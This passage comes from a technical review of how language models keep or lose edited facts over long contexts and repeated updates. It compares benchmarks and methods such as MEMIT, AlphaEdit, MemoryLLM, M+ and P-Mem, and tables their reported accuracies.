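GPT-4.1-mini's results are the clearest evidence that length matters, because the model accepts a million tokens and every list fit in full. Its single-hop accuracy at 262K was 44% of its accuracy at 32K. GPT-4o accepts only 128,000 tokens, and the test drops the earliest text when the input is too long, which removed about half of the longest list.

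These figures are not true retention ratios, because each list has its own questions and the share of questions where an outdated statement competes with the new one varies between lists. The results are also grouped by the list's total length, not by the distance from the new statement to the question.

### Questions with an outdated expected answer

Some of the multi-hop failures come from the test itself. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a program that answers the questions without a language model. The program keeps the highest-numbered value for each subject and relation, then follows the links between facts. It answered 94.0% of single-hop questions and 66.5% of multi-hop ones.

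In 67 of the program's 158 errors, the expected answer follows only from facts that the list later overwrites. One question asks for the capital of the country where Rogério Ceni's sport began. The list first gives New Delhi as India's capital (statement 158) and later replaces it with Grosseto (statement 341), but the expected answer is New Delhi. These errors may come from MQuAKE, whose documentation warns that some of its edits conflict when researchers apply many at once.

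Sixty of the 67 questions are multi-hop, and 34 of those belong to the longest list. A system that always followed the latest facts would therefore score about 85% on all multi-hop questions and 66% on those for the longest list.

However, these questions don't explain most of the failures at 262K. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 90.0% of single-hop and 60.0% of multi-hop questions across the four lists. But on the longest list, it correctly answered only 4 of the 36 multi-hop questions that the simple program got right. The model dates from 2025, so current models may do much better.

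### Facts that never reach the model

A prompt edit can't work if its statement gets cut off. Pohl and colleagues tested an in-context editor that puts every edit before the question. They compared it with MEMIT and with a version that retrieves only the four edits closest to the question. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent, pooled over the question types in each set.

| Test and editor | 1 edit | 16 | 64 | 512 | 2,048 |
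|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, all edits in the prompt | 69.5 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| zsRE, four retrieved edits | 69.5 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 74.6 |
| zsRE, MEMIT | 72.6 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| CounterFact, all edits in the prompt | 76.2 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 62.6 | 58.1 |
| CounterFact, four retrieved edits | 76.2 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 83.3 |

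The in-context editor's scores drop sharply beyond 64 edits because the rest don't fit in the model's context window. GPT-J's window holds 2,048 tokens, and a fact in FactConsolidation takes about 14, so roughly 140 facts would fill it. A million-token window would hold about 70,000. The drop therefore comes from the small windows of older models, and retrieving only a few relevant edits avoids it even on GPT-J.

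Accuracy on multi-hop questions drops with far fewer edits. On MQuAKE, the in-context editor's accuracy fell from 37.7% with one edit per batch to 19.8% with 16, even though 16 edits should still have fit in the prompt. Retrieving four edits did little to prevent the drop, as accuracy still fell from 36.7% to 21.3%.

Retrieval has a basic problem with multi-hop questions because it looks for text that resembles the question. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested six memory systems on FactConsolidation by checking whether the expected answer was among the top ten results. It was for 100% of single-hop questions, but for only 28–37% of multi-hop questions on the 6K list and 17–19% on the 32K list.

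Using a language model to pick out the facts can fail in the same way. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to extract the relevant facts in one pass. On the 6K list, the model found both of the required fact groups for only 34 of 100 multi-hop questions.

### Updating the facts before choosing among them

An update can also change which other facts the model needs. *Contract Memory Compiler* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly meeting that moves from Room A to Room B. Earlier notes place Room A on floor 2 and Room B on floor 5. When asked which floor the meeting is on, a system that picks its notes using the old room will retrieve the floor of Room A. Correcting the room afterward doesn't help, because the system still hasn't retrieved the note about Room B's floor.

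Their system, the Contract Memory Compiler (CMC), applies the updates first:

1. Before any question arrives, a language model turns each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, and records its position.
2. For each subject and relation, CMC keeps only the latest object.
3. When a question arrives, CMC finds the subjects it names and follows their current links for up to five steps.
4. The answering model receives the original statements behind those links and answers once.

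For the question about Abbiati, CMC goes from the player to his position, then the sport, then the country. Keyword search found the statement about Abbiati but missed the one about field hockey's origin.

Song and colleagues tested CMC on all 800 questions with one answering model, HY4-preview. Each row below uses the same extracted facts but a different way of choosing which ones to show.

| Facts shown to the model | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Average input tokens |
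|---|---|---|---|
| CMC | 97.25% | 78.25% | 185 |
| Chosen through old links, then updated | 97.25% | 21.50% | 195 |
| Current facts found by keyword search | 97.50% | 20.75% | 1,528 |
| Current facts found by dense retrieval | – | 33.25% | 1,535 |
| CMC's choice, but with old values | 32.00% | 11.75% | 182 |

Dense retrieval can match different wordings because it uses an embedding model, but it can't reliably find a fact about field hockey from a question that mentions only Abbiati. Multi-hop accuracy therefore depends on the number of steps. When Song and colleagues limited CMC to one step, its multi-hop accuracy fell to 5.5%. Accuracy was 54.0% with two steps and 71.75% with three.

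On the longest list, CMC answered 61.0% of multi-hop questions correctly. A system that always uses the latest facts could score only about 66%, so many of CMC's apparent errors may come from faulty expected answers.

In a separate test, Song and colleagues gave Qwen 3.5 4B a prompt containing every current fact and none of the overwritten ones. The model answered 95.25% of single-hop questions but only 22.5% of multi-hop ones, compared with 79.0% of multi-hop questions when CMC chose the facts. It could find one fact in a long list but usually failed to connect the several facts a multi-hop question requires.

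FactConsolidation suits CMC unusually well because its sentences follow fixed patterns and a higher-numbered fact is always newer. In ordinary conversations, by contrast, people mention changes in passing, describe the same thing in different words, and sometimes take corrections back.

### Facts that lose to their older versions

Even when retrieval finds the new statement, the model may not use it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested keyword retrieval with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. For 496 of the 800 questions, the retrieved text contained every fact that their program had used, but the model answered only 262 of those correctly. They recorded only the outcomes, so the results don't show why the model missed the other 234.

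In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) traced many such errors to the older version of the fact. They used single-hop questions from the 6K list and gave Qwen 2.5 7B the statements that best matched each question, up to a token limit. These statements always included the newest version of the fact. As the limit rose from 64 to 512 tokens, the average number of statements grew from about 4 to 34 and accuracy fell from 45% to 32%.

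Nearly all the errors were on the 74 questions whose fact had an older version. Accuracy on these fell from 25.7% to 12.2%, while accuracy on the other 26 fell from 100% to 88.5%. Both versions were present at every limit, so the additional errors came from adding other statements around them. Accuracy on the 32K list also fell, from 69% to 58%.

The next test kept the amount of text fixed. One prompt contained the new statement and three unrelated ones, and the other had the old statement in place of one of the unrelated ones. This swap lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 100% to 44.6% and Qwen3 14B's from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 cases where an answer changed from right to wrong, the model gave the old answer.

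Without the old statement, both models gave the new answer every time, so their training alone did not bring back the old one. Training may still have favored the old answer when the old statement was present, because the old statements are mostly true and the new ones false. Poikarayil and colleagues note that their test can't separate a preference for familiar facts from a failure to follow the order. They also developed their prompt on the same 74 questions, which may have made perfect scores easier to get.

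The automatic scoring can also mark an outdated answer as correct. On a question about the sport associated with a flanker, the new answer is "rugby" and the old one is "rugby union". A model that gives the old answer passes because "rugby union" contains the word "rugby".

Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, measured accuracy and outdated answers separately at three lengths. Their system, P-Mem, turns each incoming fact into a key, such as "author of *The Marriage of Figaro*", and a value. If the key resembles an existing one, a language model checks whether they mean the same thing. If they do, the new value becomes current and the old one stays in the store, marked as superseded. For each question, the answering model receives 12 current values. In one version, it can also look up more facts as it works through a chain.

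All the methods in the next table use Qwen3 4B. Each cell gives three percentages, for the 6K, 64K and 262K lists. The last column covers only single-hop questions whose fact had an identifiable older version. MemoryOS retrieves whole chunks of text, while the methods in the "single facts" rows retrieve individual statements.

| Method | Single-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy | Old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
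| List in the prompt | 32 / 31 / 0 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 79.7 / – / – |
| MemoryOS | 41 / 28 / 16 | 8 / 2 / 0 | 39.1 / 15.9 / 16.9 |
| Mem0 | 36 / 45 / 30 | 5 / 4 / 2 | 43.8 / 46.4 / 59.2 |
| Single facts | 71 / 72 / 86 | 17 / 12 / 9 | 37.5 / 30.4 / 11.3 |
| Single facts with order numbers | 94 / 94 / 90 | 14 / 10 / 8 | 6.3 / 5.8 / 5.6 |
| P-Mem | 95 / 95 / 88 | 41 / 21 / 11 | 4.7 / 5.8 / 4.2 |
| P-Mem with repeated lookups | 96 / 94 / 87 | 53 / 37 / 29 | 3.1 / 4.3 / 7.0 |

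The last column helps to separate missing facts from outdated ones. With the whole 6K list in the prompt, the model made 68 single-hop errors, and about 51 of them were old answers. With MemoryOS on the 262K list, only about 12 of 84 errors were old answers. Most of the others probably occurred because the retrieved chunks didn't contain the fact. (The model's window in this test was 16,000 tokens, so the zeros in the first row reflect text it never saw.)

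For single-hop questions, labeling each fact with a number showing when it arrived fixed most of the outdated answers, and P-Mem did no better than this much simpler method. P-Mem did better on multi-hop questions, where the answering model would otherwise have to choose the latest version of a fact at every step. That advantage shrank as the lists got longer, and on the 262K list the difference between 11% and 8% is within the margin of error.

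P-Mem also did much worse on natural conversations. When it used only its store of current values, it correctly answered 52.6% of 78 questions about changed facts. It gave the old value for 33.3% of the questions where that value could be identified. Plain retrieval of conversation turns did better on both measures (69.2% and 23.6%). The model often missed changes that users mentioned in passing. Even with a larger model extracting the facts, 20,141 facts were stored under 18,050 keys, so a new value rarely replaced the old one.

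### Answers that come from the weights

A long prompt may also make a model fall back on what it learned in training. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, tested this with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they chose 300 questions that it answered consistently across several wordings. They then added a passage that agreed with or contradicted the model's answer, and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

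As the input grew, Mistral and Llama increasingly gave the answer from their weights, and the trend was stronger in Llama. For example, Mistral consistently described Wang Nan as a table tennis player, even though the contradicting passage was about a speed skater with the same name. Accuracy was always higher when the passage agreed with the model, by up to 10 points on Llama.

Unrelated text that draws attention away from a prompt edit would weaken it, because the new answer is in the prompt while the old answer is still in the weights. Suppose full attention to the new statement would add 10 points to "Rome", while the weights always add 3 points to "Paris". If the statement gets 60% of the attention, "Rome" gets 6 points and the model gives that answer. If thousands of unrelated tokens reduce the statement's share to 1.5%, "Rome" gets only 0.15 points, and the model answers "Paris" again.

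Fu and colleagues did not measure attention, so their results fit this account but don't confirm it. The model may instead fail to find the passage more often as the text grows, and then give the answer it learned in training. Shared names also complicate the result, because a model that answers "table tennis player" when given a passage about a speed skater called Wang Nan may have correctly treated the skater and the table tennis player as different people.

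The single-hop result from Song and colleagues suggests that the effect may be small in newer models. With all the old statements gone, Qwen 3.5 4B still had to use many false facts from the prompt instead of true ones in its weights. It made 19 errors on 400 questions. Even if all 19 came from the longest list, its accuracy there would have been 81%. The explicit instruction to ignore real-world knowledge probably helped, and Fu and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

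If models do rely more on their weights as prompts grow, a fact edited into the weights might outlast the same fact stated in the prompt. This is untested, because Fu and colleagues studied only knowledge from ordinary training. The ten-turn comparison of user preferences also suggests this, but those preferences did not replace an old answer.

A weight edit may fail in a long prompt because the text can change the internal state that triggers it. Even ordinary knowledge in the weights can be hard to use in a long prompt. Fu and colleagues hid a fact about an author in long text and asked for it in two ways. When the question could be answered from the text alone, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99%, even with three similar facts as distractors. When the question named only one of the author's books, so that the model had to recall who wrote it, the score fell to 74%. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 99% on this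 harder version, so the difficulty depends heavily on the model.

To test the inference, researchers would need to edit a changed version of a well-known fact into one copy of a model and state the same change at the start of another copy's prompt. Both copies would then answer the same question after the same filler text, at several lengths. The share of old answers at each length would show which update lasts longer.

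## Facts written into a model or its memory during a long interaction

After an edit, a model can fail to use the new fact because of text it has since read or because a later update overwrote the fact. If the text caused the failure, the fact is still stored, and the model should answer the same question correctly in a fresh conversation. A fresh conversation won't restore an overwritten fact. Overwriting differs from adding a new version of a fact to a prompt, where both versions remain readable. Most experiments so far kept the weights fixed while the input grew, so later updates could not have caused the losses. A system that keeps learning during an interaction can lose facts in both ways.

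### A memory that loses a fixed share at every update

For one system, MemoryLLM, simple arithmetic predicts how fast old material disappears. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MEMORYLLM*, gave each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B a pool of 7,680 memory tokens. A memory token is a vector like the hidden state of an ordinary token, and the model attends to the whole pool whenever it writes. After training, only the pool changes. To store a new passage, each layer does the following:

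1. It processes the passage together with the 256 newest memory tokens.
2. It takes the last 256 hidden states of the result as new memory tokens.
3. It deletes 256 old memory tokens at random and adds the new ones.

If the pool holds N tokens and each update replaces K of them, the average share of a passage's tokens that survives t later updates is

(1 − K/N)^t.

Here K/N is 256/7,680, or 1/30. A passage keeps 71% of its tokens after 10 updates, 51% after 20 and 36% after 30. In general, when the pool is much larger than each update, about 1/e of the tokens, or 37%, remain after N/K updates.

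To compare this curve with the model's recall, Wang, Gao and colleagues stored a passage that answered a question, stored other passages after it, and then asked the question. After 20 updates, the model still did better than it did without the passage, but worse than the curve predicted. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, accuracy was 39% right after the passage was stored. If accuracy without the passage were 10%, the curve would predict about 25% after 20 more updates.

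The paper calls this curve a theoretical upper bound, but the bound holds only if accuracy falls in proportion to the number of surviving tokens. On SQuAD, accuracy was above the curve at the second step, perhaps because losing a few tokens did no harm. At later steps, recall could fall faster than the number of surviving tokens. For example, if an answer depends on two particular tokens, the chance that both survive 20 updates is only about 26%.

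Larger pools and smaller updates slowed forgetting, as the formula predicts. With 5,120 tokens in the pool, replacing 256 at a time leaves 60% of a passage after ten updates, while replacing 512 leaves 35%. But compressing each passage into 128 tokens cut accuracy on SQuAD to 25% at the first step. When the researchers blended old and new memory tokens instead of deleting some, the model sometimes couldn't fully recall even the latest passage.

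Two other MemoryLLM results are not evidence of long retention. The model's performance did not decline over 650,000 updates, but each question in that test was about the passage it had just stored. The model also gave the new answer for 98.5% of CounterFact edits, but Wang, Gao and colleagues did not retest those edits after further updates. Their retention test used ordinary passages, which don't have to replace an old answer.

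### Keeping the tokens that drop out

*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) is a successor that moves the deleted tokens to a long-term store. When the model answers a question, a trained retriever picks 2,560 tokens from the store and adds them, in order of age, to the 10,240 in the ordinary pool. The paper reports that this extended retention from under 20,000 tokens of text to over 160,000.

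The store accounts for only part of that gain, because M+ also uses a newer base model (Llama 3.1 8B) and longer training documents. A version with both changes but no store retained facts for about 50,000 tokens on SQuAD and 30,000 on a set of Google search questions. Adding the store roughly tripled the range on SQuAD.

After 160,000 tokens and about 300 updates, the ordinary pool alone would keep 0.05% of the first passage's 256 tokens, which is less than one token. The retriever recovered about 30% of them, compared with 3% for random selection, so the model could often answer without most of the passage's tokens. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) uses the same kind of store but retrieves all of a document's memory tokens together, so it can't return only part of a passage.

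The M+ retention test has only 100 questions per dataset. It also omits the obvious comparison with Llama 3.1 reading all the text directly, up to its limit of 128,000 tokens. The store holds up to 150,000 tokens and then discards the oldest. At the rate in this test, it would start discarding after roughly 300,000 tokens of text.

MemoryLLM and M+ write to their memory every time they read in a passage, so we can't tell from their retention curves how much forgetting is due to interference from the extra text and how much is due to the loss of stored tokens.

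### Retesting old edits as new ones accumulate

In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how later edits to a model's weights affect earlier ones, with no filler before the questions. They made 500 edits in a row and, after every tenth, retested all the edits so far. They defined an edit's age as the number of edits made after it.

One set of edits changes the ages of invented people, such as Benjamin White's from 50 to 37. The other consists of multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network, such as which account discussed using AI in space missions. The researchers used four models to test MEMIT, WISE, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit, a newer method for long series of edits.

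On the invented people, only AlphaEdit worked well. No other editor exceeded 20% accuracy on the newest edits for any model, and the two Llama models produced almost no real words after editing with MEMIT. The table shows AlphaEdit's results. The half-life is the age at which accuracy first falls to half its starting level, and the last column is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the question is reworded.

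| Model | Newest edits | Average over all ages | Half-life, in edits | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 8% | 39 | −5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 51% | 236 | −16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 80% | 452 | −56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | 97% | over 500 | −93 |

The edits that lasted longest were also the most sensitive to wording. On DeepSeek-R1, AlphaEdit lost almost nothing over 500 edits when the question was "How old is Benjamin White?" When the question was reworded as "What is Benjamin White's age?", accuracy can't have been above 7%. Llama 3.1 lost far more but probably answered many more of the reworded questions correctly. An edit that works only for one exact wording may overlap less with later edits, which would help it last, but Gu, Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

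Like a retention ratio reported without its starting score, the half-life can look good even when few edits worked in the first place. On Llama 3, WISE had a half-life of 52 edits, longer than AlphaEdit's 39, but it got only 2% of the newest edits right.

An edit's age is also tied to its place in the series. An edit can reach an age of 400 only if it was among the first 100, when earlier edits had done little damage to the model. Results for the oldest edits therefore come from a small group made under favorable conditions. Making the same edits at different points in the series would separate the effect of age from the effect of position.

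On the social-network questions, UltraEdit got 74% to 92% of the newest edits right and averaged 55% to 67% across edits of all ages. Gu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the links between these facts help a model recall them. But random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, and some answers are easy to guess, such as National Geographic for an account that discussed space missions. Without scores for the unedited models, it is unclear how much the edits contributed. WISE scored only 26% to 40% on the newest edits. Half of that is below chance, so its half-lives of 271 to 448 edits mean little.

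### Forgetting, or never having learned

Testing early and late edits after a series is complete helps show whether a poor score comes from forgetting. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning methods did considerably better on the last quarter of the edits than on the first quarter, a clear sign of forgetting. WISE did about equally badly on both. The paper attributes this to interference among edits, but the scores would also be similar if most of the edits had never worked.

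*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a model after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit. On questions about the edited facts themselves, the model did fairly well on the last 200 edits but much worse on the first 200. On questions about the consequences of an edit, it scored around 0.4 for edits of nearly every age, so most of that weakness was there from the start.

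How quickly AlphaEdit's edits are lost depends heavily on the test. *MEMOIR* (2025) made 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 and found that AlphaEdit still scored 71% on the first 100, which is hard to reconcile with a half-life of 39 edits. The two tests use different questions, and zsRE scores can be too high, depending on how the output is graded. The paper's own method, which spreads edits across different subsets of the weights, kept about 90% of the first 100.

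An average over all edits can hide the loss of the oldest ones. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores edits in a separate memory that the model consults under certain conditions, and it reports high success through 5,000 edits. Each test covers every edit made so far, so the first 100 edits make up only 2% of the final test. Losing all of them would lower the average by at most two percentage points.

Training on richer material may slow forgetting. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught a model new facts through stories in five successive batches and reported only a modest decline on earlier batches. However, five batches is a much shorter series than 500 separate edits.

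None of these tests adds long text before the question, so they don't show how the effects of long text and later edits combine. Suppose half of all edits survive 500 later edits, and 80% survive 8,000 tokens of filler. If the two effects are independent, 40% should survive both. A lower figure would mean that each effect makes the other worse, which is plausible for weight edits because added text changes how much of each stored correction a layer applies. The LLaMA2 tests by Dai and colleagues may be an example of this. With a few words added before the question, MEMIT did far worse on a larger batch of edits than on a smaller one. But they don't report results for the larger batch without added text, so the number of edits alone could explain the drop.

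### Old facts that should remain available

Sometimes a later edit should not erase an earlier one, because each fact is true for its own date. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, collected 513 dated facts from 2024 and 2025, such as who was the world's richest person on a given day, and asked Llama 3.1 8B about each date. The unedited model answered 11.3% correctly. After editing with WISE it answered 11.1% correctly, with MEMIT 8.0% and with ROME 2.9%, while LoRA fine-tuning raised the score to 71.2%. Retrieving the dated facts and adding them to the prompt gave 80.3%, or 92.4% with a method that also arranges them by time.

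Liu, Cao and Li present one case as an example of overwriting. After the edits, the WISE model's answer for the richest person was Elon Musk on all five dates tested in 2024, although Bernard Arnault or Jeff Bezos was the richest on three of them. The last edit in the series set the answer to Musk, which fits their explanation. But the edits may have had no effect, since an unedited model whose training data end in December 2023 might well produce the same answer, and WISE's overall score was almost identical to the unedited model's.

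LoRA's much better result also isn't a fair measure of resistance to overwriting, because LoRA training used batches of facts and repeated passes over them. ROME and MEMIT did damage older knowledge. Accuracy on questions about events before 2024 fell from 45.9% to 10.8% with ROME and to 25.2% with MEMIT.

### Facts from long conversations in the weights

An assistant could also write what it learns about a user into its weights, so that the conversation no longer has to fit in the prompt. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) built LoCoMo-Edit to test this, using seven conversations from LoCoMo, a collection of very long synthetic dialogues. The test has 893 questions, of which 503 are single-hop, 183 are multi-hop and 207 are about time. A language model turned the knowledge behind each question into a plain statement, and the editor wrote 5 to 10 statements into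 the weights at once.

Locate-then-edit methods have trouble storing several facts about the same person. The key comes from the person's name, so a fact about someone's job and another about their hobby have nearly the same key but need different corrections. MEMIT-Merge fits one correction to all the facts about a person. RoSE, by Liu, Si and colleagues, does the same but uses eight phrasings of each fact. It also drops the matrix that summarizes the keys of ordinary text, because that matrix can magnify small differences between a statement and a question.

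The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, where 100 is a perfect match. Each cell gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Temporal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 / 11.0 | 13.7 / 12.8 | 5.1 / 1.6 | 11.3 / 9.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 7.5 / 11.4 | 12.9 / 12.7 | 8.5 / 1.5 | 8.8 / 9.5 |
| MEMIT | 15.1 / 12.4 | 15.7 / 14.0 | 8.7 / 1.5 | 13.8 / 10.4 |
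| MEMIT-Merge | 17.2 / 16.6 | 17.3 / 19.2 | 11.2 / 4.0 | 15.9 / 14.4 |
| RoSE | 22.3 / 26.9 | 23.5 / 28.7 | 19.1 / 14.7 | 21.9 / 24.5 |

Even the best method scores below 25 overall, after only a handful of edits and with the relevant facts already picked out. The paper doesn't compare this with putting the same statements in the prompt, which would show how much of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves.

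To explain the failures, Liu, Si and colleagues measured how much random noise a correction could tolerate before the model stopped giving the right answer. On Qwen, the limit averaged 92.9 for a single fact but 23.3 for several facts about one subject. Changing a statement into a question or instruction shifted the edited layer's output by 26.1 on average, above the smaller limit. Without the matrix, the shift was 17.4. This may explain the failures, but random noise is a poor stand-in for a change in wording, because a small shift in a harmful direction can do more damage than a large random one.

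LoCoMo-Edit uses facts from long interactions but doesn't measure how long the edits last. All the edits are made at once, and the model answers questions without seeing the conversation. Liu, Si and colleagues state that RoSE isn't suited to learning facts one after another, because it has to update everything about a person at once. An assistant that learned a user's job on Monday and a new hobby on Friday would have to write the job again along with the hobby.

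### Forgetting by rule

A memory outside the model can forget on a schedule that its designers choose. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, built a system in which a language model turns each conversation turn into short facts. Each fact starts with a weight of 1, which then falls with every turn:

w = e^(−λt), where λ = λ₀ · e^(−0.15k).

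Here t is the number of turns since the system last retrieved the fact, or since it stored the fact if it has never retrieved it, and k is the number of retrievals so far. A fact leaves working memory when its weight falls below 0.1. For facts about current matters, λ₀ is 0.05, so a fact that the system never retrieves leaves after 46 turns. Each retrieval resets the weight to 1 and slows later decay, so a fact with ten retrievals lasts 206 turns after the latest one. Passing details decay much faster (λ₀ = 0.69) and leave after about four turns, while basic facts about the user never decay.

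When a fact leaves working memory, the system moves it to an archive, which it searches for every question. When a new fact replaces an old one, the system marks the old one as invalid but keeps it. The 46-turn limit therefore has little to do with the kind of forgetting that matters for a weight edit. A later weight edit can damage a fact that nobody decided to remove, and there is no archived copy.

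Edogun and colleagues compared the system with ordinary retrieval from the transcript on 1,985 LoCoMo questions. Both used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and answered each question back to back. On the four question types that similar studies report, the system scored 71.4% and transcript retrieval 64.6%, and the system used 34% fewer retrieved tokens. With a fifth type included, the scores were 63.4% and 61.4%, a difference that chance could explain.

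Most of the advantage came from questions about time, where the new system led by 25.5 points. When it stores a fact, it converts a phrase such as "two weekends ago" into a date. With transcript retrieval, the model often repeated the relative phrase, for example answering "last year" when asked when someone had painted a sunrise.

Storing short facts also has a drawback, because it discards the original wording. On the four main question types, the new system led by 9.6 points when the expected answer was one or two words long. It trailed by 3.1 points when the expected answer was nine or more words long, but that difference was within the margin of error.

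The comparison doesn't show whether the decay rule helps, because the two systems differ in many other ways and the researchers didn't test theirs with decay switched off. In a separate test, they let the weights influence which facts the system retrieved, and it found the answer 5.3 percentage points less often. A question can still depend on a fact that no one has mentioned for 50 turns.
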